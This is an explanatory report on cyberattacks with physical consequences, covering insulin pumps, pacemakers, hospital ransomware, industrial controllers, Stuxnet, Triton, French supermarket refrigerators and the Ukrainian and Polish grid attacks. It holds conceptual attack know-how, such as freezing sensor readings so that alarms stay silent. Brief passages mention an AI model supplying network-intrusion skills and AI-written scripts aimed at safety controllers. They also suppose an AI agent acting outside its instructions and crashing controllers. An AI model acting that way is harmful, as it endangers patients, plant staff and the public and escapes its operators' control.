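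A dose limit can block the most extreme insulin doses, but it still allows some very dangerous ones because it must permit enough insulin for a large meal. Suppose one unit of insulin covers 10 grams of carbohydrate and, without food, lowers glucose by 2 mmol/L. A meal with 80 grams of carbohydrate needs 8 units, so the limit must be at least that high. Without a meal, those 8 units would in theory lower glucose by 16 mmol/L, more than twice the starting level of someone at 7 mmol/L. An intruder who can change the pump's settings may be able to raise the limit if it is stored as a setting, but not if the manufacturer has fixed it in the firmware.

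In June 2019 the FDA advised patients to replace certain Medtronic MiniMed insulin pumps because someone nearby could have connected to them by radio and changed the insulin delivery. Medtronic could not adequately fix the old pumps with an update. Some patients had chosen these pumps because the open radio let them connect homemade software that adjusted their insulin automatically, and switching to a more secure pump meant losing that treatment.

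A second warning, in September 2022, covered the MiniMed 600 series. An intruder could again have made the pump deliver too much or too little insulin, but this time only if they were nearby while the user was pairing the pump with another component, which limits the opportunity to a few minutes at a time.

Ordinary faults have caused far more recorded harm to pump users. In November 2026 the FDA announced a recall of some Tandem Mobi pumps that wrongly detected a blockage and stopped delivering insulin until the user responded. Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths associated with the problem by 28 October, according to Newsroom America's *FDA: Tandem Diabetes Recalls Tandem Mobi Insulin Pumps* (2026). The FDA also warned in February 2025 that users had missed phone alerts they thought they had switched on, and that some of these cases may have contributed to severe harm,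 including death, according to AONL (2025), an organisation of nursing leaders.

These faults give some idea of what an attack could do, because a pump that stops after a false alarm affects the body the same way as one that an attacker stops. The Tandem injuries occurred even though the pump sounded an alarm, so an attacker who could also silence the alarm would presumably cause more harm.

### Monitors, heart pumps and the latest notices

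In January 2025, US agencies warned about patient monitors made by the Chinese company Contec and also sold under the Epsimed name. The monitors display temperature, heartbeat and blood pressure in hospitals and homes. According to Claims Journal's *US FDA Identifies Cybersecurity Risks in Certain Patient Monitors* (2025), the FDA warned that outsiders could control the monitors remotely, that the networks they connect to might be compromised, and that, once online, the monitors could collect patients' personal data and send it out.

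A monitor gives no treatment, so a false display can injure a patient only by misleading someone. A nurse might miss a failing heart or treat a fall in blood pressure that has not happened. Staff at the bedside can compare the screen with the patient, but that check is weaker when the patient is at home or on a ward where one nurse watches many screens from a central station.

The Automated Impella Controller, which runs a small pump that takes over part of the heart's work, leaves less time for checks. In October 2025 its maker, Abiomed, told hospitals that an intruder with network or physical access could cause a loss of control or an unexpected stop, which could kill the patient. The FDA's *Alert* (2025) put the recall in the agency's most serious class and reported no attacks or injuries. Abiomed's immediate remedy was to take the controllers off the network, and hospitals could otherwise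 go on using them as before.

In March 2026, CISA updated an advisory on powered wheelchairs made by WHILL. In October, JVN (2026), a Japanese vulnerability database, relayed medical advisories on gene-sequencing and medical-imaging software. Its medical advisories of 1 December covered another imaging toolkit and Mirth Connect, which passes records between hospital systems. None of the October or December advisories concerned an implant. A fault in software that moves test results could still affect a whole hospital, whereas a flaw in a short-range radio exposes patients one at a time.

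### Whether anyone has attacked a patient through a device

The FDA's list of its alerts on vulnerable medical devices runs from 2013 to January 2025 and includes the pacemakers, pumps and monitors above. The agency writes on its *Cybersecurity* page that it knows of no injuries or deaths associated with cybersecurity incidents in any of these cases. It is also not aware of anyone purposely targeting a specific device or system in clinical use.

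This is good evidence that such attacks are rare, but weaker evidence that none has happened, because an attack could go unnoticed. An implant has little memory to spare for a security log. If an elderly heart patient dies, doctors would consider many likelier causes before suspecting a radio message, and any evidence in the implant may be buried with the patient. A pump user who receives too much insulin might well blame it on miscounting the carbohydrates in a meal.

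There are also reasons to expect few attacks. A criminal who wants money can get more from a hospital than from one patient, and someone who wants to kill a specific person and can already get close to them has simpler methods. A public figure who is hard to approach alone but easy to pass in a crowd is a more plausible target.

### The 2017 pacemaker update

In August 2016 Muddy Waters, an investment firm that profits when a company's shares fall, published a report on vulnerabilities in St. Jude's implants. St. Jude contested the claims and sued for defamation (The Washington Times, 2017). Muddy Waters had an interest in alarming people, but the FDA confirmed that the pacemakers had exploitable vulnerabilities, and on 29 August 2017 it announced new firmware from Abbott, which by then owned St. Jude.

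Without the firmware update, an unauthorised person with commercially available equipment could have changed the pacemaker's commands, drained its battery or made it pace the heart wrongly. The update required any equipment that tried to communicate with the pacemaker to provide authorisation. According to the FDA's *Firmware Update to Address Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* (2017), the vulnerabilities affected 465,000 implanted devices in the United States, and the agency knew of no patient who had been harmed.

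Patients had to visit a clinic for the firmware update because the maker's server could not install it at home. According to Fox Business' *Abbott Releases New Software Updates to Protect Pacemakers From Hacking*, a doctor held a wand over the implant, and the process took about three minutes. During the update, the pacemaker ran in a backup mode at 67 beats per minute. The clinic visit was inconvenient, but it would probably also have stopped an intruder on the server from using this route to rewrite the firmware on thousands of pacemakers.

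Any firmware update can fail. The FDA published the failure rates of St. Jude's earlier updates, and multiplying those rates by 465,000 gives the expected number of failures if every patient had the update.

| Malfunction | Earlier rate | Expected among 465,000 devices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incomplete update, so the old firmware reloads | 0.161% | 749 |
| Loss of the programmed settings | 0.023% | 107 |
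| Loss of diagnostic data | None reported | No estimate |
| Complete loss of function | 0.003% | 14 |

A doctor can fix most of these failures by repeating the update or re-entering the settings, which the FDA advised clinics to save beforehand. The 14 complete losses are the serious ones, but that figure is uncertain because the FDA did not state how many updates the rate was based on. If the rate came from a single failure in about 33,000 updates, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from less than one complete loss to about 78 among the 465,000.

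As a rough comparison, suppose that a disabled pacemaker is equally bad whether an update or an attacker disables it, and that the update blocks every attack. Updating everyone then prevents more harm than it causes if at least 14 of the 465,000 patients (about 1 in 33,000) would otherwise suffer an attack that disables their pacemaker during the life of the device. The true threshold is lower because a failed update happens in a clinic with a doctor present, while an attack could happen far from medical help. The FDA also suggested that patients who depend on their pacemaker have the update done where temporary pacing and a replacement were at hand.

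Nobody could say whether the risk of attack was above or below that threshold. By the statistical rule of three, if an event has not occurred in n cases, its rate is probably below 3/n. For 465,000 devices this gives at most about three attacks, well under 14. That would argue against the update only if the future resembled the past and doctors would have noticed an attack. The public had known about the flaws for only a year, and one person who built and shared a working tool could have suddenly raised the rate.

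The FDA left the choice to doctors and patients. It advised against replacing the pacemakers as a precaution and asked doctors to discuss the update at the next regular visit, taking into account the patient's dependence on pacing, the age of the device and the patient's preference. Given how little anyone knew about the attack risk, this seems sensible. Someone with a new device who needs pacing only occasionally risks little by accepting the update, but a patient who depends on the pacemaker for every heartbeat has little to gain from new firmware if the device is due for replacement next year.

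### Access in an emergency

Password-protecting an implant, the obvious defence against tampering by radio, could kill the patient by locking out emergency staff. Someone with a defibrillator may collapse a thousand kilometres from home and be unconscious while their regular clinic is closed. The device may be giving painful shocks for no good reason, or surgeons may need to change its settings before an operation. Ambulance or emergency room staff who have never met the patient then need access within minutes. The implant has to give them that access while still blocking attackers.

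One way to override a heart implant predates radio security. A strong magnet held over the chest typically stops an implanted defibrillator from delivering shocks and makes a pacemaker pace at a fixed rate until the magnet is removed. Anyone can do this without a password, but it does not let a doctor choose new settings.

Makers can put the credential in the clinic equipment, so that any genuine programmer can access any implant of that make. Abbott's update did this, with its programmer and bedside transmitter providing the authorisation. An emergency room that owns the right programmer can then treat a patient it has never seen. The credential keeps out people with home-built radios, but Halperin and colleagues also considered an attacker who has a commercial programmer. Hospitals own many of these machines and may lose or resell them. If they all share one secret, extracting it from a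 single machine could expose every patient with that make of implant.

A patient could carry a personal code on a card or bracelet. Ambulance crews already look for medical bracelets, but people take them off and codes go out of date.

An implant with a proximity check might accept new commands only from equipment held against the skin, on the assumption that few attackers can get as close to the patient as a doctor can. Signal strength is a poor measure of distance, because a distant attacker can transmit at higher power, and a pair of relays can make a faraway programming device appear close. Measuring the signal's travel time is harder to fool, but it requires precise electronics in a device with a tiny battery. Even a perfect check would not stop an attacker standing next to the patient on a crowded train.

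The implant's battery limits all of these schemes. Replacing it usually means surgery, and a flood of false messages can drain it if the implant runs complicated checks on each one. Halperin and colleagues therefore proposed "zero-power" defences, which run on energy from the incoming radio signal instead of the battery. One alerts the patient with a sound when somebody tries to communicate with the implant. Another sends a temporary key through the body as sound, which equipment against the skin can pick up. But an unconscious patient will not react to a warning, a patient in a noisy street may not hear it, and a sensitive microphone nearby might pick up the key.

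Denning and colleagues moved the work of controlling access to the implant onto a device the patient wears, called a "cloaker." While the cloaker is present, the implant accepts commands only from people the patient has approved. When an ambulance crew takes it off, the implant accepts commands from anyone, so the crew needs no code. The patient can recharge the cloaker's battery.

The same rule creates a weakness, because an implant that unlocks when the cloaker is missing also unlocks when the patient leaves the cloaker in the bathroom, when its battery runs out or when a thief takes it. An attacker might also jam the cloaker's signal so that the implant can't detect it. Keeping the implant locked in these cases would bring back the danger to the unconscious patient. Engineers have also proposed a worn shield that jams strangers' messages to the implant. The shield can protect implants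 already in patients' chests, since the implant itself needs no change, but a sufficiently powerful transmitter could overwhelm it. Both designs also require patients to wear a visible reminder of their illness every day, for protection against an attack that nobody is known to have suffered.

### Deaths during hospital outages

Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organisation's files or systems until it pays. When ransomware infects a hospital, doctors may lose access to patient records, test results, scans and telephones all at once. In 2017 the WannaCry attack infected more than 80 hospitals in the UK's National Health Service, leading to diverted ambulances, cancelled operations and delayed cancer care, according to *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff and colleagues, 2023).

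Straw, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, reviewed 59 studies from 13 countries and searched health forums on Reddit. They listed 316 reported harms and risks to patients, 132 from the studies and 184 from Reddit posts. The posts are anonymous and cannot be checked against medical records. The list is useful for showing how an outage can harm patients, but it cannot be used to calculate how often this happens.

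Attackers disrupted connected equipment by taking down the networks it relied on, without needing to understand the devices or send them false commands. Hospitals lost the use of their radiotherapy machines, along with the record of doses patients had already received. Laboratory refrigerators, door locks, nurse-call alarms and fetal monitors failed. In one post, hospital staff described a monitor that had tracked the mother's heartbeat while everyone believed it was the baby's; the baby later died. People with diabetes lost access to their glucose sensors at home.

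The best estimate of deaths comes from Neprash and colleagues, whose results Straw and colleagues summarise. They linked ransomware attacks on American hospitals from 2016 to 2021 to the records of Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. Among patients already in hospital when an attack began, deaths in hospital rose by 34% to 38%. If 3 in 100 such patients would normally die, that is about one extra death per 100. Neprash and colleagues estimate 69 to 76 extra deaths among Medicare patients in total, or about one a month over the six years. Any extra deaths among patients not covered by Medicare, including most younger people, would add to that total.

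During an attack, ambulances go elsewhere and planned operations stop, so the people who arrive that week may be sicker or healthier than usual. Studying only patients admitted before the attack avoids this serious problem. A simple comparison of attacked and unattacked hospitals would also mislead, because their patients probably differ. *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack* found that attacked hospitals were larger, more profitable and more likely to offer trauma and emergency care. Comparing the same hospitals before and during an attack removes much of this difference. However, a hospital in crisis may transfer or discharge its healthier patients early, which would raise the death rate among those who stay even if nobody received worse care.

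The evidence from WannaCry is harder to interpret. *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality*, a study of English hospitals, found that being affected by the attack was associated with a mortality index 7.3 points higher in 2017 (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 11.1). But the index covers the whole year and the main disruption lasted about a week, so it is hard to believe that the attack caused an increase that large. Hospitals with outdated computers may also have had old buildings, tight budgets and too few staff, which could explain both the malware infections and the higher mortality.

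An attack on one hospital also affects others nearby. Dameff and colleagues found longer waits, more ambulance arrivals and more patients leaving without treatment at emergency departments next to an attacked hospital. Pham and colleagues, also summarised in the review, studied people taken to neighbouring hospitals after a cardiac arrest outside hospital. The share who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5% during the attack. One such survivor among 22 patients would give 4.5%, so the number of cases was probably small, and a few different outcomes could have changed the result a great deal. A fall in survival is plausible, because minutes matter after a cardiac arrest. The problem is worse in rural areas, where the nearest unattacked hospital was four to seven times further away than in cities.

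Individual deaths are difficult to attribute to cyberattacks. In June 2024 ransomware hit Synnovis, which runs blood tests for several London hospitals. The attack contributed to a shortage of blood and, as Straw and colleagues report, to 170 incidents of patient harm and one confirmed death. The hospital trust that confirmed the death named a long wait for a blood test result as one of several contributing factors. In Germany in 2020, news reports blamed an attack for the death of a woman whose ambulance went to a more distant hospital, but prosecutors could not establish that the delay had killed her. In the United States, a family settled a lawsuit over the death of a baby born during an outage, so no court decided the cause of death.

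None of these studies attributes an attack to AI, and Neprash and colleagues' data end before capable chatbots were on sale. However, ransomware groups need the office-network skills that Claude supplied in the Mexican water case, and can attack hospitals without knowing anything about pacemakers. If AI doubled the number of successful attacks on American hospitals, and each did as much damage as before, the estimate for 2016 to 2021 would imply roughly one additional Medicare death a month. Hospitals that can work on paper for a week, or restore their systems within a day, would reduce that number whether or not AI wrote the malware.

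## How a false command to a plant becomes physical damage

A ransomware group can harm patients by shutting down a hospital's network, without knowing how any of the machines work. Damaging a plant by operating its equipment is harder, because the intruder has to find a command that the controller keeps executing and that drives the process into a dangerous state before a person or an automatic system reverses it. Many false commands don't meet both conditions.

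### What happens to a command inside the controller

Suppose a programmable logic controller (PLC) controls the inlet valve of a water tank and completes one scan, from sensor reading to valve command, every 20 milliseconds. The water level is on target, so the PLC holds the valve half open.

An intruder overwrites the stored valve command with "fully open". At the next scan, the logic recalculates the valve position from the water level and replaces the false value with "half open". The valve's motor needs 30 seconds to travel from closed to open, so in the 20 milliseconds between scans it moves less than 0.1% of the way. The controller accepts the false command, but the effect on the water is too small to measure.

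As with the thermostat, the intruder needs a more lasting change, such as the one the Rockwell attackers made to the control logic. Even a lasting change may do little if someone has closed a hand valve upstream, or if the intruder has raised the target level by only 10 centimetres in a tank with a metre to spare.

To choose a harmful change, an intruder needs to know which stored number belongs to which valve and how the process responds when that valve moves. TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* reports that Dragos has seen several groups mapping control loops inside plants and copying configuration files and alarm data, which suggests that some intruders are gathering this knowledge. Alarms, operators and safety systems still stand in their way, so Dragos goes too far in calling this "the removal of the last practical barrier" between access and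 physical consequences.

An AI model can read public drawings and process manuals for an attacker as well as device manuals, as Katell Thielemann of the research firm Gartner pointed out to TechTarget. That should help attackers with standard equipment, but the drawings of a particular plant are rarely public, which is presumably why intruders steal them.

### Eight minutes to an overflow

Suppose the intruder keeps the inlet valve open. The tank has a floor area of 10 m², and water flows in 0.02 m³ per second faster than it flows out. The normal water level is 1 m below the rim.

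rate of rise = extra inflow ÷ area = 0.02 ÷ 10 = 0.002 m per second

time to overflow = headroom ÷ rate of rise = 1 ÷ 0.002 = 500 seconds

The staff and the equipment therefore have a little over eight minutes. The table shows one possible sequence of events in that time, with an alarm at 0.4 m above the normal level and a separate level switch at 0.8 m.

| Time | Rise in level | What happens if everything works |
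| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 s | 0 m | The inlet valve opens and stays open |
| 200 s | 0.4 m | The high-level alarm sounds in the control room |
| 290 s | 0.58 m | The operator has checked that the alarm is genuine |
| 320 s | 0.64 m | The operator has stopped the supply pump, and the level starts to fall |
| 400 s | 0.8 m | If the operator has not acted, the level switch cuts power to the supply pump |
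| 500 s | 1 m | If the switch has also failed, the tank overflows |

The alarm only alerts the operator, who then has 300 seconds to act. That is enough time in a staffed control room, but not if the only employee on duty is half an hour's drive away. The level switch works without an operator. In its simplest form, it is a float on an arm, wired directly to the pump's power supply.

These safeguards depend on different information. The alarm usually takes its reading from the same sensor and PLC as the control loop. If the intruder freezes that reading at its normal value, the alarm stays silent and the operator's screen shows a steady level. The float has no connection to the PLC, so the water still lifts it after 400 seconds.

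The tank fills no faster when an AI agent finds the right valve in minutes instead of weeks. The agent's speed might matter more once the operator responds, since an agent connected to the plant could reverse each correction within seconds. Dragos had seen no autonomous AI disrupting real infrastructure, so for now this possibility has to be studied in tests such as PLCBench.

The time available to stop a false command before it causes damage varies widely between processes. Pressure in a chemical reactor can pass its limit in seconds, so designers cannot rely on an operator to intervene, while frozen food takes hours to thaw. Some processes have enough margin that even a successful command does no harm. In April 2025, someone who guessed or knew a weak password opened a valve at a Norwegian dam (Ginter, Hale and Walhof, 2026, *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report*). For four hours the dam released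 497 litres per second more than normal, but the river can carry 20,000 litres per second, so the public was in no danger.

### Safety systems and the arithmetic behind them

The level switch is a very small safety system. In a refinery or chemical plant, a safety system has its own sensors, logic, and valves or switches, and it "trips" when the process passes a limit. Engineers usually design it so that losing power also trips it. For example, compressed air might hold a fuel valve open against a spring, so that the valve closes if the air or the control signal fails.

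Designers estimate how often such protection will fail by multiplying the frequency of the initial fault by each safeguard's chance of failing. For example, an ordinary fault, such as a stuck valve, might start to overfill a tank once in ten years. The alarm, including the operator's response, might fail 1 time in 10, and the trip 1 time in 100.

accidents per year = 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/10,000

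That is one accident in 10,000 years. The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, meaning that a failed alarm does not make a failed trip more likely. Engineers know that this is never quite true, because a flood or a careless technician can disable both at once. If that happens 1 in every 1,000 times the plant needs them, the chance of losing both rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 2 in 1,000, or one accident in about 5,000 years. Designers can allow for an increase of this size.

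An intruder can break the assumption completely, because the same person can open the valve, silence the alarm and disable the trip. The three failures then don't have to coincide by chance. The table below assumes one intrusion every 100 years, a rate chosen only to show the effect.

| What starts the overfilling | How often | Alarm fails | Trip fails | Accidents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
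| An ordinary fault | Once in 10 years | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | One in 10,000 years |
| An intruder who controls the alarm and the trip | Once in 100 years | Always | Always | One in 100 years |
| An intruder who controls only the alarm | Once in 100 years | Always | 1 in 100 | One in 10,000 years |

In this case, intrusions set off dangerous events a tenth as often as ordinary faults do, but they cause a hundred times as many accidents if the intruder can reach every system, including the safety trip that shuts the plant down automatically. Putting the trip out of the intruder's reach brings the accident rate back to about what it was from ordinary faults alone.

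Even the last row is a little optimistic. A trip that fails 1 time in 100 may do so because it is out of service for about 1% of the year. The timing of a stuck valve is unrelated to the maintenance schedule, but an intruder who has read the schedule can wait until the trip is out of service.

Ginter and colleagues go further and argue that engineers should not model cyberattacks as probabilities at all. They write that software fails predictably, because an attack that works against a particular flaw works every time. This is a good reason not to give a password or a firewall a failure rate, as engineers do for a relief valve. But owners still have to decide how much to spend on protection, and for that they need some estimate of how likely an attack is. Ginter works for Waterfall Security Solutions, which sells hardware that lets data leave a plant network but not enter it, so the company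 benefits if owners distrust software.

Safeguards can also lose their independence without an intruder. Suppose a water company lets one AI system run the pump, choose the alarm limits and summarise the alarms for the operator. If the system misjudges the water level, that one mistake may lead it to open the valve, set the alarm too high and report a normal level to the operator, though the float switch would still work.

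### False readings at Natanz and in Lviv

Stuxnet, malware that security researchers found in 2010, is the best-known case of software destroying machinery. It spread on USB drives, among other routes, and attacked Siemens controllers at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where thousands of centrifuges spun uranium gas at very high speed. It made the centrifuges run too fast and then too slow, which stressed the rotors. Inspectors' records suggest that Iran removed about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010. Outside analysts attribute much of this to Stuxnet, although the centrifuges also often broke down on their own.

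The operators saw normal readings throughout. According to Ralph Langner, a German control-system specialist who analyzed the code, an earlier version recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor data and replayed it in a loop while it closed valves and let the pressure rise. A later version suspended the controller's normal program, so the speeds on the operators' screens stayed at their last normal values.

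Neither the alarm nor the operator could catch the Stuxnet attack, because both relied on data from the compromised controller. Unlike most intruders, the attackers had detailed knowledge of one plant and almost certainly the support of a state. They probably also had centrifuges to practise on. A language model might have written some of the code faster, but nobody could have learned from a public manual how those particular centrifuge rotors break.

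In January 2024, attackers cut the heating to more than 600 apartment buildings in Lviv, Ukraine, for almost two days in freezing weather. Dragos linked the attack to FrostyGoop, malware that sends commands to industrial controllers in a common message format. Commands to the heating company's controllers led to false measurements, and the system malfunctioned. The attackers had also replaced the controllers' firmware with an older version that lacked monitoring, so staff could not properly see what was happening. As far as anyone has reported, the attackers did not try to destroy equipment.

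Buildings cool slowly. As a rough illustration, take a flat at 20°C when it is −5°C outside, and assume the difference shrinks by a third each day. The flat is at about 12°C after one day and 6°C after two. The heating company therefore had many hours before the cold became dangerous for most residents, but the repairs took even longer. A slow process only helps if staff can fix the fault in time, and restoring many controllers one by one takes a long time.

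### A furnace without a controlled stop, and a safety system as the target

In its annual report for 2014, Germany's federal office for information security described an attack on a steel mill. The attackers used deceptive emails to enter the mill's office network, then moved into the production network. Control components failed one after another until staff could no longer shut down a blast furnace in a controlled way, and the plant suffered massive damage.

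The office never named the mill, and its account is a few paragraphs long. The office said the attackers knew a good deal about industrial controls and production processes, but it did not establish that they meant to damage the furnace. They may have been exploring or stealing information and done more damage than they intended.

An intruder can seriously damage some plants just by taking away control. A tank is safe with its pump off, but a furnace full of molten iron needs cooling, and operators have to shut it down in the right order. An AI agent acting outside its instructions could cause the same damage without choosing a harmful command, for example by crashing several controllers while trying to list them.

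In 2017 attackers who had broken into a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia targeted its safety system. They reached the computer that engineers used to program the safety controllers and used it to load malware, later named Triton, that was meant to let them alter the controllers' logic. A shutdown in June looked like an equipment fault. In August a safety controller tripped when its redundant processors compared their programs and detected a mismatch. The plant shut down safely, and investigators found the malware.

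The attackers probably shut down the plant by accident while developing a way to cause physical damage, according to FireEye, the security company that investigated. In 2022 the United States charged an employee of a Russian government research institute over the attack.

After attackers disable a safety system, something still has to go wrong with the process to cause an accident, but it can be an ordinary fault that they did nothing to bring about. In the worked example above, such a fault starts to overfill the tank once in ten years, and the alarm fails 1 time in 10. With the trip secretly disabled, this leads to an accident once in 100 years.

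Triton also shows how the third row of the table can turn into the second. An intruder can't reach the float switch because it contains no software, but a safety controller is a computer that engineers need to program and like to monitor from the control room. Each connection they add to do this gives an intruder another possible way in. Safety controllers were also among the targets of the AI-written Siemens scripts.

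### The supermarket refrigerators

The October 2026 attack on French supermarkets took far less skill than Stuxnet or Triton, and it disabled an alarm at about 700 sites. According to a statement by the Paris prosecutor, Laure Beccuau, reported in Blick's *Des hackers iraniens soupçonnés d'avoir ciblé des supermarchés*, the attackers used the refrigeration controllers' web interfaces to start defrost cycles of unlimited length and switched off the alerts that should have sounded when the probes got too warm.

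In normal operation, ice builds up on a refrigerator's cooling coils, so the controller periodically stops the cooling and warms the coils to defrost them. According to Clubic's *Derrière les frigos piratés à 50 °C* (2026), this usually takes no more than about two hours a day. ITPro's *French fridges hacked in country-wide supermarket attack* reports that the attackers reset the target temperature to 50°C and forced a constant defrost. The defrost better explains how a refrigerator could reach 50°C, because that requires a source of heat. Raising the target temperature only stops the cooling, so the contents drift towards room temperature.

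It stayed at that temperature for about six hours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *French cybersecurity authority warns attack may be ongoing* (2026). The manager of a supermarket in Gradignan, near Bordeaux, thought the attack had begun at about 11 p.m. His staff found out at 4 a.m., when a delivery driver saw that the stock room had flooded because the heat in the cold room had set off the sprinklers. At a shop in Paris, an alert that reached a supplier at 4 a.m. saved most of the fresh fruit and vegetables, but the freezers had already reached nearly 40°C.

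The time limit on defrosting and the over-temperature alert were both settings in equipment that the attackers controlled, so neither was an independent safeguard. The sprinklers were independent, because a typical sprinkler head opens when heat bursts a small glass bulb, which can't be disabled through a web page. But sprinklers protect the building, and they act late. A simple thermostat wired into the heater's power supply could have stopped the warming hours earlier. Some refrigeration equipment has such a cut-out, but it is unclear from the published accounts whether the affected units had one or, if they did, why it didn't prevent the heating.

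The prosecutor counted about twenty fires. If each was at a different site, roughly 3% of the sites had one. Nobody has reported a death or serious injury, perhaps partly because most of the shops were closed. The Intermarché chain said it lost tens of millions of euros in one day. The finance minister said that France's food supply was not at risk, since the attack had affected about 700 of the country's 10,000 supermarkets.

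At first, some experts doubted that a state was responsible because the attack was so simple. Ken Munro of Pen Test Partners, a British security firm, said it could easily be "kids messing around" and asked why a nation state would attack only some French refrigerators, according to Interaksyon's *Investigators hunt French supermarket fridge hackers, no claim of responsibility* (2026). On 9 November the prosecutor opened a judicial investigation into the head of Shahid Kaveh, a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and his two deputies. She cited the unit's characteristic methods, the use of Farsi and internet addresses that led to devices in Iran. *La France accuse l'Iran d'une cyberattaque contre les rayons réfrigérés des supermarchés* reports that France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, went further and said he could confirm that the Revolutionary Guard had carried out the attack.

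Clubic notes that US agencies know the same unit as CyberAv3ngers, the group behind the 2023 attacks on water controllers. It also cautions that an investigation is not a conviction and that attackers can disguise an internet address. The attribution looks fairly strong, because prosecutors and the government both made it publicly, but outsiders have not seen the evidence. Munro's argument was weak even if the attribution is wrong, because, as Ginter and colleagues point out, states also try to control costs and have good reason to use the cheapest method that works.

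The prosecutor's published account does not mention AI. The attackers needed to find exposed web pages, get past weak protection and understand a defrosting menu. A language model could help with all of this, as could the instruction manual.

### Counting attacks with physical effects

In the most useful yearly count, which comes from a vendor, Ginter and colleagues found 57 cyberattacks with physical consequences in 2025, down from 76 in 2024. They publish the full list so that readers can check what each attack involved.

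The list includes only deliberate, publicly reported attacks that the researchers are highly confident about. Each must also have had a physical consequence in manufacturing, building automation, heavy industry or critical infrastructure, including transport. A delay in production counts, even if the attackers never touched any plant equipment. The entries include attacks on a Norwegian newspaper that could not print a single edition and on Jaguar Land Rover, whose factories stopped for up to five weeks at an estimated cost to the British economy of $2.5 billion.

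Under these rules, "physical consequences" covers much more than damage. In *Consequential OT Breaches Dropped in 2025*, Ginter writes that the 57 attacks "caused real-world damage in heavy industry", but his own list does not support this. Most entries are cases of stopped production, late deliveries or cancelled flights, and no injuries are listed. Outsiders operated equipment or changed its instructions in only a handful of the attacks, including those on the Norwegian dam, a small Polish hydroelectric plant that stopped generating and a Canadian water utility where someone tampered with the pressure.

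Some companies shut down a plant as a precaution because they do not trust it to run safely while intruders are in the office network. The share of the 57 cases that were of this kind is unknown, because public reports on 65% of them did not explain how the attack had affected operations, and the researchers stopped publishing a breakdown. In earlier years, about 30% of cases were precautionary shutdowns, 30% came from direct compromise of plant equipment, 30% from dependence on a disabled office system, and 10% from problems at suppliers or customers. If those shares still held in 2025, about 17 of the 57 cases would be precautionary shutdowns.

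Changes from one year to the next are also hard to interpret. According to the vendor's report, attacks by states and hacktivists (politically motivated amateurs) doubled. Peterson (2026), in *Number of cyber incidents with a physical impact down in 2025*, points out that they rose from 7 to 14, with state attacks falling from 6 to 3 and hacktivist attacks rising from 1 to 11. He considers the numbers too small for percentages. A quick calculation supports him, since 21 attacks split at random between two years would divide at least this unevenly about 19% of the time. The fall in ransomware cases, from 45 to 23, is harder to put down to chance and accounts for most of the overall decline.

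The true number of attacks is certainly higher than 57, but how much higher is disputed. Ginter and colleagues argue that there cannot be a huge hidden total. Their stronger argument is that people notice when the lights go out or a factory closes, so the missing cases are probably mostly small. They also cite a 2025 SANS survey in which only about 10 of 330 respondents had suffered an incident that degraded or stopped their engineering systems. If anything, that result suggests a large hidden total, because the same 3% rate across 10,000 industrial companies would mean 300 incidents a year. But 300 is not a sound estimate of attacks, because the survey was not a random sample and included mistakes by staff.

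The list also leaves out some events that matter for connected devices. It excludes hospitals and, in general, retail chains, because their networks differ from those of industrial plants. It also excludes attacks that destroy controllers without interrupting service, such as those on Polish wind and solar sites in December 2025. The French attack, which involved about twenty fires, may not count toward the 2026 total at all, depending on how the researchers classify a supermarket's cold room.

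## Power stations, grids and failures across many devices

The attack on Polish wind and solar farms in December 2025 did not interrupt their output. Ten years earlier, attackers in Ukraine used electricity companies' own control systems to black out whole districts, and engineers restored power by hand within hours. Intruders have reached power systems several times since, but no publicly known attack has caused a long blackout. Some researchers think many small devices acting together could cause a longer one. That risk is harder to assess because nobody has tried such an attack on a real grid.

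### Two outages in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, intruders remotely opened circuit breakers, the switches that connect and disconnect power lines, at three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies. SANS and E-ISAC (the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing security information) found that about 225,000 customers lost power. A customer is usually a household or a business, so more than 225,000 people were affected.

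The attackers also tried to slow the repairs. OT Security Notes (2026), a set of lecture notes, describes how they flooded call centres with fake calls, wiped workstations, sabotaged backup power supplies and corrupted the converters that linked the control systems to substation equipment. Staff drove to the substations, switched the equipment to manual control and closed the breakers themselves. SANS reported that power was back everywhere within 3 to 6 hours, while the lecture notes give 1 to 6 hours. Rebuilding the computer systems took months. SANS warned that utilities more dependent on automation might not be able to restore large parts of their networks manually.

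The second attack, on 17 December 2016, hit a single transmission substation north of Kyiv and cut power to part of the city for about an hour, until engineers again closed the breakers by hand. The attackers had operated the breakers remotely in 2015, but this time malware called Industroyer, or CrashOverride, sent the commands in the message formats that grid equipment uses.

Joe Slowik, then at Dragos, argued in 2019 that the attackers had intended something much worse. The malware also tried to disable protective relays, which disconnect a line when they detect a fault. If this had worked, engineers would have reconnected lines that had no protection, and a fault could have destroyed equipment. The attempt failed because of a programming error. Slowik inferred the intention from the code, so it is not certain. If he was right, the attackers expected engineers to restore power manually,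 as they had done successfully the year before.

### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during cold, snowy weather, attackers struck several Polish energy sites within hours of each other. The table draws on the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national incident-response team, and on the team's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, which revealed the attack on the smaller heating plant. Both plants are combined heat and power plants, which generate electricity and heat homes.

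| Site | What the attackers damaged or stopped | Effect on supply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 30 wind and solar farms | Remote-control equipment in the substations, some operator computers and, in two cases, protective relays | Generation continued, but grid operators lost contact with the farms |
| Large plant heating nearly 500,000 customers | Data on some computers; security software stopped most of the destruction | No reported loss of heat |
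| Smaller plant heating about 50,000 residents | A steam turbine and the water treatment system stopped | A short outage inside the plant; customers kept heat and electricity |
| A manufacturing company | Files on office computers | Not an energy supplier |

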